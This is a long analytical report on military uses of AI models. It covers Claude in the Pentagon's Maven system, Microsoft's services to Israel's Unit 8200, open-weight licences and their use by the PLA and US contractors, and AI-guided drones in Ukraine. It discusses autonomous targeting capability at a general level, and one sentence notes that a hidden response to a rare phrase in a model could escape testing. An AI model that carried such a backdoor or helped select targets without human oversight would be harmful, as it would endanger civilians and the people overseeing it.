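Defense One still argues that AI contributed, because Maven let planners move from possible targets to strikes faster than they could check the data. This is plausible, but the preliminary finding shows only that Central Command failed to catch the error, not that a slower process would have caught it. A staff working with paper maps could also have trusted the agency's list. To blame Claude, an investigator would need evidence that it moved the school up the ranking or summarised the file in a way that hid a warning.

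Anthropic's restrictions would not have helped in either case. As far as anyone knows, a person approved the target, so the ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not apply. A model trained to refuse unlawful strikes would have had no basis for refusing this one, because the record described a military building.

### Claude after the ban

The federal ban on Claude came with a six-month phase-out, so the military could use Claude during that time without violating it. Two of the Post's sources said the military planned to keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. Headlines such as *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) give the impression that the military defied the president.

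Some units stopped using Claude much sooner. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, citing the department's guidance, said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Three days earlier, Bloomberg had reported Stanley's remark that the department needed more than a month just to begin the transition.

Pentagon users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026), while Michael expected little disruption (MeriTalk, *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*). Michael was closer on the timing, if his September account of Maven's switch is right. Vincent reports that he also said in September that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But Michael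 had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to praise Claude's replacements.

Hegseth's six-month deadline, originally 27 August, moved twice. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a 180-day order that moved it to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. This may be because Judge Rita Lin had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier, but the memo gives no reason.

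The exclusion was still in force at the final deadline because the appeals court had upheld it four days earlier. The evidence that the Pentagon finished on time is Michael's forecast in September that the remaining classified work would move by the end of the month. According to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*, Michael said that over 90% of Anthropic's AI had already been removed from all the department's systems. He did not explain whether he was counting programs, users or requests, so the rest could be a few forgotten tools or something important.

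Contractors' use of Anthropic products is harder to count, and the Pentagon's count depends partly on what contractors report. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors in July to find and report any Anthropic product by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. But Breaking Defense points out that software companies buy from and build on one another, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude.

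### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

OpenAI's models reached the Israeli military through Microsoft, which resells them on its Azure cloud alongside data storage and its own AI services. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, based on internal company data and interviews, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024, the data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes.

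These figures measure how much the military used the services, but not what it used them for. The 200-fold rise may also reflect very low use beforehand. The AP learned the purpose from people such as an Israeli intelligence officer, who said that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. This would put the commercial services in the early steps of the kill chain, with separate Israeli software doing the targeting. The AP also heard of targeting mistakes that began with wrong machine translations from Arabic, but this does not establish whose model produced the translations.

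OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military and pointed to its usage policies. The reply is compatible with the AP's findings, because the military was Microsoft's customer.

After a review, Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers, largely in the Netherlands. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. Some sources said the unit had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

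Microsoft ordered a second review, this time with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by Israel's defence ministry and their storage and AI services. Smith did not name the AI services, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI's models.

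Microsoft based the decision on its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not accuse the unit of using Azure to choose bombing targets, which was the more serious allegation and would have been much harder to prove from the company's records. The military kept its other Microsoft services, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. The Guardian reported that the unit transferred them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The report does not prove that they arrived there. But if its account of the move is right, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

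### Seeing a breach and ending a service

Microsoft could end the service because it ran the machines and controlled the accounts. Anthropic had no account to close because it had handed Claude Gov over to others who ran it. In these cases, the ability to cut off service came from hosting a model rather than developing it. OpenAI had developed some of the models available to the Israeli military, but Microsoft reportedly made the decision to cut off services.

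Microsoft relied on the Guardian's reporting to find the breach. Smith credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft could not obtain itself, because it had promised its customers not to look at their content. The second review used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found enough to act on. Microsoft presumably had much of that evidence during the first review, but it needed someone to tell it what to look for, and perhaps also publicity to make it look harder.

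Anthropic has shown that it can detect military misuse on systems it can monitor. In September 2026 it disclosed that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. However, Anthropic had no direct view of how US forces were using Claude against Iran.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for a while, but this did not give the company enough leverage to make the Pentagon accept its two restrictions. In February the official who spoke to Axios conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. The department kept using the copies it had and accepted the burden of switching.

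The military's dependence on a model gives the developer leverage but also makes that leverage dangerous to use. Withdrawing the model in the middle of a war could endanger troops or civilians, and the developer would share the blame. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so none of them has the bargaining position that Anthropic had at the start of 2026.

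Israel was in a different position because storage is easier to replace than a language model that users have built into their work. Unit 8200 reportedly needed only days to move its recordings, so Microsoft would have had little leverage even if it had threatened to withdraw storage before the articles appeared. Microsoft also faced no equivalent of the supply chain designation. An American company that disabled a service US forces depended on would now have to contend with Trump's June memorandum, so Microsoft's decision is weak evidence that a developer could do the same to the Pentagon.

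### From a model's output to a strike

To show that a model caused a strike, an investigator would need the request, the model's answer, the file the commander relied on and the record of the attack. They would also need to know what the staff would have done without the model. In the Iran case, the first four items were on classified systems run by the Pentagon and its contractors, and Anthropic did not have them. In the Israeli case, Microsoft had billing and storage records but had promised not to read the content. Israeli intelligence officers also combined the material with informants, drone footage and other sources before anyone chose a target.

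Leaks fill some of these gaps, but leakers choose what to reveal. The official who described the Venezuela episode to Axios wanted to portray Anthropic as an unreliable supplier. Users who like Claude have reason to exaggerate the difficulty of replacing it, and Palantir gains when its demonstrations make Maven look indispensable. The leaks about Unit 8200 are stronger evidence because the reporters had documents and Microsoft's review later supported part of the story, though not the claim about air strikes.

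Attribution also becomes less careful as a story spreads. The Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped the military find and rank targets. In the Washington Examiner's later article, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, Claude itself had "allowed" the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. The number is the same in both accounts, but the second leaves out the vision models, the map, the aircraft and the planners.

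## What licences and procurement records show about open weights

Microsoft could cut off part of the Israeli military's service because it ran the machines. When users download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer has no account to close. Meta, which published the Llama models, says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. It offers an email address for reports of misuse, so it relies on others to notice a breach. It also cannot recall the copy, so the only remaining constraints on the user are the licence and whatever law applies.

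Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can close accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven hosts for the company's newest large model. But a customer who loses an account with one host can download the same weights and keep using the model.

### Licences with and without a military ban

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The rule is as broad as the one OpenAI deleted in January 2024, so an analyst who asks Llama to rank vehicles for a strike breaks it. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates the policy by reference, which makes it part of the contract. Meta imposed the ban in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and kept it in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use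 Policy*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek prohibited "military use in any way" in its model licence of October 2023, and the first version of its V3 model, released in December 2024, still carried that clause. A month later DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The change removed the military ban, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek wanted military customers, because the company advertised the new licence as freedom to build products and to train other models on R1's output.

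A developer that wants its model to count as open source cannot ban military use in the licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten points of the usual definition of open source, one of which rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", which include warfare. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) accordingly reserves the term "fully open" for models under approved licences such as MIT and Apache.

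OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a very short usage policy that asks users to comply with applicable law. In effect, OpenAI gave everyone who downloads gpt-oss the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon later demanded from its suppliers. Meta has partly moved the same way. Its small Muse Glimmer model, released in August 2026, has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The much larger Muse Spark Open, which followed in October, has Meta's own licence. Meta's announcement describes that licence only as "limited commercial terms" and does not mention armed forces.

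| Model | Release | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 2023 to 2025 | Meta's own | Forbidden unless Meta makes an exception |
| DeepSeek V3, first version | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT | No restriction |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | MIT, with a duty on very large products to display the name | No restriction |
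| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Whatever the law allows |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction in the licence |

Each release has its own licence, so the terms for Kimi K2 do not automatically apply to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### ChatBIT and Meta's exceptions

Chinese military researchers ignored Meta's ban on military use within a year of Llama 2's release. On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers further trained the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answer military questions. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence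 and supporting operational decisions.

The paper is good evidence that the researchers built the model, but it does not indicate whether the PLA had put it into service. The researchers trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorised" and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI. The researchers needed no loophole to do what The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls "sidestepping" the licence, because they had the weights and Meta had no way to stop them.

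No developer is publicly known to have enforced an open-weight licence against a military user. Meta may terminate the Llama licence if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. To enforce those terms against China's Academy of Military Science, Meta would have to sue in California, as the licence requires, overcome a foreign state's immunity and get the academy to obey the ruling. It would also have to show what it lost on a model it gives away, and American courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. DeepSeek also banned military use, at least on its earlier models, but a Chinese company is very unlikely to sue the Chinese army.

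A licence has more effect on companies that fear being sued. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partners, including Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI. NDTV reported that Meta made the same offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025, Meta added NATO and several European and Asian allies. These companies and governments had reason to want permission, so before November 2024 the ban may have restrained the armed forces Meta was willing to serve more than it restrained China's.

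Meta kept the ban for everyone else and still considers requests for prohibited uses case by case. Anthropic also combines a strict public policy with exceptions for chosen governments. But an agency may already have Llama when Meta rejects its request, whereas it cannot get Claude Gov without Anthropic's approval.

### American adaptations of Llama and gpt-oss

Most American uses that Meta and its partners have publicised are office work. Clegg's examples include an Oracle tool that summarises aircraft maintenance documents. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into a text tool that runs on its own premises and uses the model to write code and analyse data.

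Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI to the government, adapted Llama for uses closer to the kill chain. Clegg wrote that the company was fine-tuning Llama, meaning training it further on specialised material, for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Scale sells the result as Defense Llama. The Intercept reported in November 2024 that an advertisement for it showed the model suggesting guided bombs for an F-35 to drop on a concrete building. Weapons experts who read the model's answer called it worthless. The advertisement shows that Scale was offering the model for targeting, but it doesn't show that any officer relied on it.

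Contractors have since adapted gpt-oss as well. EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up, trained the smaller of the two models on about 1.6 million records from military documents and websites to produce a version that runs without a network connection. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company reported that this version matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of its tests of knowledge about combat, battlefield medicine and cyber operations. EdgeRunner wrote those tests itself, and a model that answers questions about doctrine correctly may still apply it badly in combat.

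OpenAI keeps the models it supplies to the Pentagon in the cloud and treats this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. But the smaller of its open-weight gpt-oss models needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good consumer laptop has. A military unit can therefore run it where OpenAI has no monitoring program or engineer. OpenAI's refusal to deploy on local devices covers its best models but not all of them.

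The two positions are not quite contradictory, because gpt-oss is weaker and takes only text. It could not spot a launcher in a drone's camera image, but it could rank a list of vehicles that other software had detected, or turn a commander's order into instructions for several drones. A contractor that downloads gpt-oss for these tasks has not agreed to OpenAI's red lines.

### What Chinese procurement records show

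The PLA publishes some of its requests to suppliers, and by 2025 it was asking for Chinese models by name in some of them. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share, though most military purchases have nothing to do with AI. Private companies won most of the contracts.

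Reuters did its own search of tenders and patents and found about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown researchers had seen, according to the copy of its investigation in Taipei Times (2025). The two counts cover different periods and documents, and both are small enough that a few misread notices would change them noticeably.

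The largest samples contain less about DeepSeek. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in the same two years and identifies 1,560 winning organisations. With so many suppliers, the PLA is unlikely to depend on the consent of any single developer. But both samples end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

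There is less public evidence about Alibaba's models, which include Qwen. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* says its researchers have reviewed PLA requests to deploy models trained by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, but gives no count for each company.

The kinds of document also differ in how close they come to showing a weapon in use. A paper or patent describes an idea, and a tender describes something a buyer wants. An award shows that the army agreed to pay a supplier, who may still fail to deliver. The state arms maker Norinco went further in February 2025, when it unveiled a combat-support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, as Reuters reported, but arms makers also unveil vehicles that no army buys. Other projects in the investigation include robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets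 by themselves. Taiwan News summarises this work as China using DeepSeek "to develop autonomous weapons", which is fair if read as a claim about development rather than deployment.

Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects have begun and that a senior aircraft designer's team uses DeepSeek in its research. They do not identify a fielded weapon in which DeepSeek chooses targets. The records could omit one, since an army has good reason to keep its most sensitive projects off a public website.

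Chinese military authors disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology recommend DeepSeek for combining radar, satellite and drone data in electronic warfare, Cheung and Lau write. Specialists at an artillery and air defence academy warn that R1 is too large for small autonomous machines and that V3, which they consider more compact, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The size comparison is doubtful, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further and both have 671 billion parameters, far too many for a small drone. A drone running "DeepSeek" probably uses one of the small versions of R1, which DeepSeek built on other companies' models, including Meta's Llama. A Chinese tender for DeepSeek could therefore result in the PLA using a model derived from Llama.

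Under R1's own licence, the PLA needs no permission for any of this. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use.

### How far behind are the free models?

A military that cannot get a closed model on its own terms, or does not want to depend on one, gives up less by downloading an open model than it would have a few years ago. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open models' scores on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

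Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry puts the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their open models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. If so, Raschka's three-month figure understates the gap on unfamiliar tasks, such as recognising an enemy's camouflage.

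None of these indexes measures targeting. A model from early 2026 may be good enough for much of the work in the kill chain, such as translating an intercepted call or sorting reports. An army may care more about whether a model works under jamming than about a few extra points on an index.

The best open models are still too big to run on a small device in the field. Meta ran Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which would fit in a headquarters tent but not on a drone. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, accepts images and video and can run on a laptop in compressed form. Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models, has a demonstration that asks Muse Glimmer to find the bridge in a picture and return its position. A soldier could type "launcher" instead of "bridge", so one free model could at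 least attempt the analyst's whole request, from detecting the vehicles to ranking them. The demonstration doesn't establish how accurate the model would be on aerial images of a battlefield.

### Control for the user, none for the developer

The strongest argument for open weights is sovereign control. A supplier cannot disable or alter a copy that a military has downloaded, as the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might do with its model. The argument is even stronger for America's allies, because a British or Japanese ministry that rents a closed American model depends on both a foreign company and that company's relations with Washington. Clegg also hoped that American open models would become a global standard that reflected democratic values. But ChatBIT showed that a licence does little to make users follow those values, and anyone with the weights can train away behaviour they dislike.

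Open weights give a user sovereignty only as long as its copy of the model is good enough, because it still depends on someone else for the next version. The best open models are Chinese, so a Western military that avoids them gives up about three more months of progress, by Raschka's figures. Whether that matters depends on the task.

Openness also helps with inspection, though less than its supporters often suggest. A defence ministry that has the weights can test a model on secret material for as long as it likes and measure its internal activity. It can also keep the version it tested, which partly addresses the fear that a supplier could tamper with an update. But testing could still miss a hidden response to a rare phrase. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training-data information that the open-source definition for AI requires. Nvidia comes closer than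 most, publishing much but not all of the data for its Nemotron models, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

Derivative models make the problem worse, because a contractor may not know which one is inside a product it buys. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls the supply chain for AI software "incredibly difficult to audit". Some Chinese military authors have similar worries about DeepSeek, including manipulation by an adversary and data leaks.

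In exchange for these benefits, the developer loses any way to distinguish between users after publication. It can withhold the model, but only from hospitals as well as armies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needs open models to compete with China's, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). His first point addresses the worry about developer control, because a company that can stop an army from using its model can also stop anyone else. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

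Withholding American weights would also achieve less now than it would have in 2023. The ChatBIT researchers started from Llama 2 when Chinese open models were weaker. Today they could start from Kimi or DeepSeek, so an American company that kept its weights private would deny them only the second-best free option. Withholding could have a larger effect on a military that wants a small model for a particular device, because an American model may be the best available for that purpose. But the developer would have to decide whether to withhold the weights before publication, without knowing who would download them or what systems they would be used in.

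## What captured drones show about commercial chips and open software

When a drone crashes without exploding, investigators can take it apart, identify who made its computer and camera, and sometimes read its software. Contracts and licences don't provide this evidence. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that depend on chips and software from civilian makers, including some who object to military use.

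### From wreckage to supplier

After soldiers or police recover a drone, specialists make the warhead safe, open the body and photograph the circuit boards. The markings on a chip usually identify its maker and model. If the chip has a serial number, the maker may have a record of the distributor that bought it. Investigators then use customs and company records to trace the chip from one reseller to the next, until they reach the weapon's factory or a trading company that won't answer their questions.

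C. J. Chivers reported in The New York Times Magazine (2025) that examinations of downed drones by Conflict Armament Research, a private company that investigates arms, indicate that Russia is adopting weapons with AI. Russia relied on foreign electronics before it used these drones. In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 Russian military systems.

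The main public collection is War & Sanctions, a database that Ukraine's military intelligence agency runs. *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), its entry on one computer from a Russian attack drone, includes a photograph, the product name (Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit), the maker and the maker's home country. The entry also includes a request for information on how the part reached Russia, but it doesn't describe the software.

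The agency sometimes names suppliers. For the V2U, another Russian attack drone, it listed the Russian company Khimevraziya and two Chinese companies, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, as key suppliers of components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. This does not establish that any of them supplied the Nvidia computer.

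Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, used the database to trace where the parts most relevant to AI come from. In January 2026 it held more than 5,350 components from all kinds of Russian weapons. Bondar looked only at the 705 that were processors, memory or sensors from drones. American companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

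This seems to conflict with iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, which says most of the V2U's hardware is Chinese. But the V2U's Chinese parts include motors and batteries, which Bondar left out. Bondar also classified each chip by its maker's headquarters, regardless of where Russia bought it, and writes that China is now the main channel for Western chips reaching Russia. The percentages also include every processor that could in theory support AI, so some of the 465 probably did simpler work, and they are shares of database entries rather than of drones flown.

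### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, portable Russian jammers cut the link between pilot and drone within roughly 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect, so the pilot loses control just before the strike. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signal as the drone descends.

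With on-board vision, a drone can keep steering towards its target after jamming cuts the pilot's connection. The pilot selects the target while the connection still works, and software on the drone then follows it in the camera image. Jamming the pilot's signal no longer helps the defender, who has to shoot the drone down, catch it in a net or confuse the software. Some units use drones on fibre-optic cables instead, but the cable adds weight and limits range.

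CSIS reports that this kind of navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its figures imply a range of 3.5 to 8 times. It also says that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. The benefit is therefore much smaller for a unit with good pilots.

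These numbers come largely from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Nobody tested both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. An officer who tests new technology for Ukraine's Khartia Brigade told Chivers that weapons with AI tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right, since software helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or has lost the signal.

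| System | Reported figures | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's add-on module (Ukraine) | About $50 to $100 each; in serial production | Maker, to CSIS |
| ZIR add-on kit (Ukraine) | Locks on from 1 km; flies alone for up to 3 km | Apparently the maker, in CSIS |
| Underdog add-on module (Ukraine) | Locks on from 2,000 m, up from 400 m; over 50,000 supplied by the end of 2025 | Apparently the maker, in Chivers |
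| X-Drone's software (Ukraine) | On more than 30,000 weapons by late 2025 | Maker, to Chivers |
| Bumblebee drone (Ukraine) | "Over 70-percent" direct hits; more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | Maker's sales pamphlet, seen by Chivers |
| Molniya drone (Russia) | 30 to 80 km; about $300, or $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link | Press reports, in Bondar |
| V2U drone (Russia) | 40 to 60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine; warhead of up to 3 kg | Ukrainian analysts and press reports, in Bondar |

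Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced that year. Two companies had together supplied more than 80,000 modules and weapons by the end of 2025, if their own figures are right. Russia is also putting AI features into drones at scale. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that began as a volunteer project, has basic target tracking. Drones under full human control are still far more common on the Ukrainian side and cause most of the injuries.

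### Following a target and choosing one

A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. The Molniya's software detects contrast and movement and does not classify the object as a tank or a car. During a test that Chivers watched in western Ukraine, a pilot used Underdog to chase a moving car with an unarmed drone. The screen briefly showed an option to lock onto the van in which the pilot was sitting, and the pilot laughed and steered away. The software could follow either vehicle equally well, so the pilot had to choose the right one.

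Recognition software on the Bumblebee, a drone supplied to Ukraine by a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws green squares around soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot still has to designate the target. X-Drone's software is more autonomous on some long-range missions, when it takes the drone to an area such as a seaport and then finds and attacks a kind of object its makers have trained it to recognize, such as an oil tank.

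Going from marking targets to attacking one automatically can take only a small technical change, but the software may pick the wrong target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart on their own and still relied on people. Evidence from captured Russian drones has since shown that this is no longer true of all drones.

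### The V2U and the Shahed

In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence published its findings on the V2U and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists its computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small processor board for robots and cameras. Bondar gives the Leetop part as an A603, so either the Russians changed the design or one of the accounts is wrong.

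The strongest physical evidence is the lack of a modem in later V2U drones. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have controlled them. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could have steered these later drones after launch. That alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. But the V2U also carried a camera and a computer, and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a small open-source network that detects objects in images.

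The V2U's behaviour is harder to interpret. According to Bondar, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the group chose its own targets. But Russia was still putting modems in V2Us at the time, so an operator may have seen the vehicles and civilians and redirected the drones. The later drones without modems are better evidence of autonomy than this attack. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference.

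The case is weaker for the Shahed, the much larger long-range drone that Russia first got from Iran. Ukraine shot down one of a new series, labelled MS, in Sumy Oblast in June 2025 and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025). Defence Intelligence said the computer could compare camera images with stored models to select targets automatically. But Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the first Shahed with an AI module, confirmed that month, also had a radio control system. An operator could therefore have watched the video and chosen the target, with the computer only tracking it or cleaning up the picture.

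Russia's Lancet attack drone may not use everything its chip can do. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reported that an Nvidia Jetson module let the drone seek and track objects autonomously. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone told Bondar that the Lancet's final manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot.

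### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that no human pilot had guided the drone. They said that an operator had programmed it to fly to that station and that, near the end, it selected its exact target, most likely a propane tank.

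This case has better evidence than the others because investigators could read the software. Ukrainian officials said the Nvidia module was unencrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code showing what the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks. The drones had no antennas for an operator's signal, and the group of about six that attacked that day transmitted nothing, according to Meduza's summary of the article (2026).

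Still, outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. Officials showed the reporters two other drones from the same campaign that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained Jetson Orin computers. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters also relied on officials for the contents of the code. The drone hit a wall, so nobody saw it reach the object it had supposedly picked.

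Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous if it could attack only the tanks at that station, and autonomous if it would have attacked anything tank-shaped it came across. A developer whose red line covers only autonomous weapons would have to decide which kind this drone was.

Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters ordered to destroy everything they encountered killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a single test about two years ago. If that is true, the Zaporizhzhia drone was not the first to kill without a person choosing the final target. But the claim comes from a company that makes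 such drones, and no one has published wreckage or code to support it.

### Which drones end up on the workbench

Investigators see an unrepresentative sample of drones. A drone that works as intended usually destroys itself, so the best specimens are ones that failed, ran out of power or were shot down. If Russia's most reliable drones rarely land intact, the public record will overrepresent its prototypes and failures. Encryption skews the evidence further. CSIS says that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it. If a Russian unit did the same, investigators could recover the chip but not readable code.

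Both governments also choose what to publish. Ukraine wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to publicise an American computer in a Russian drone and no reason to reveal what is in its own drones. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no other source had confirmed the Ukrainian agency's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon. Nvidia's confirmation of the photographs from Zaporizhzhia is valuable because the company had no interest in finding its product there, but it covers only the hardware, not the software running on it.

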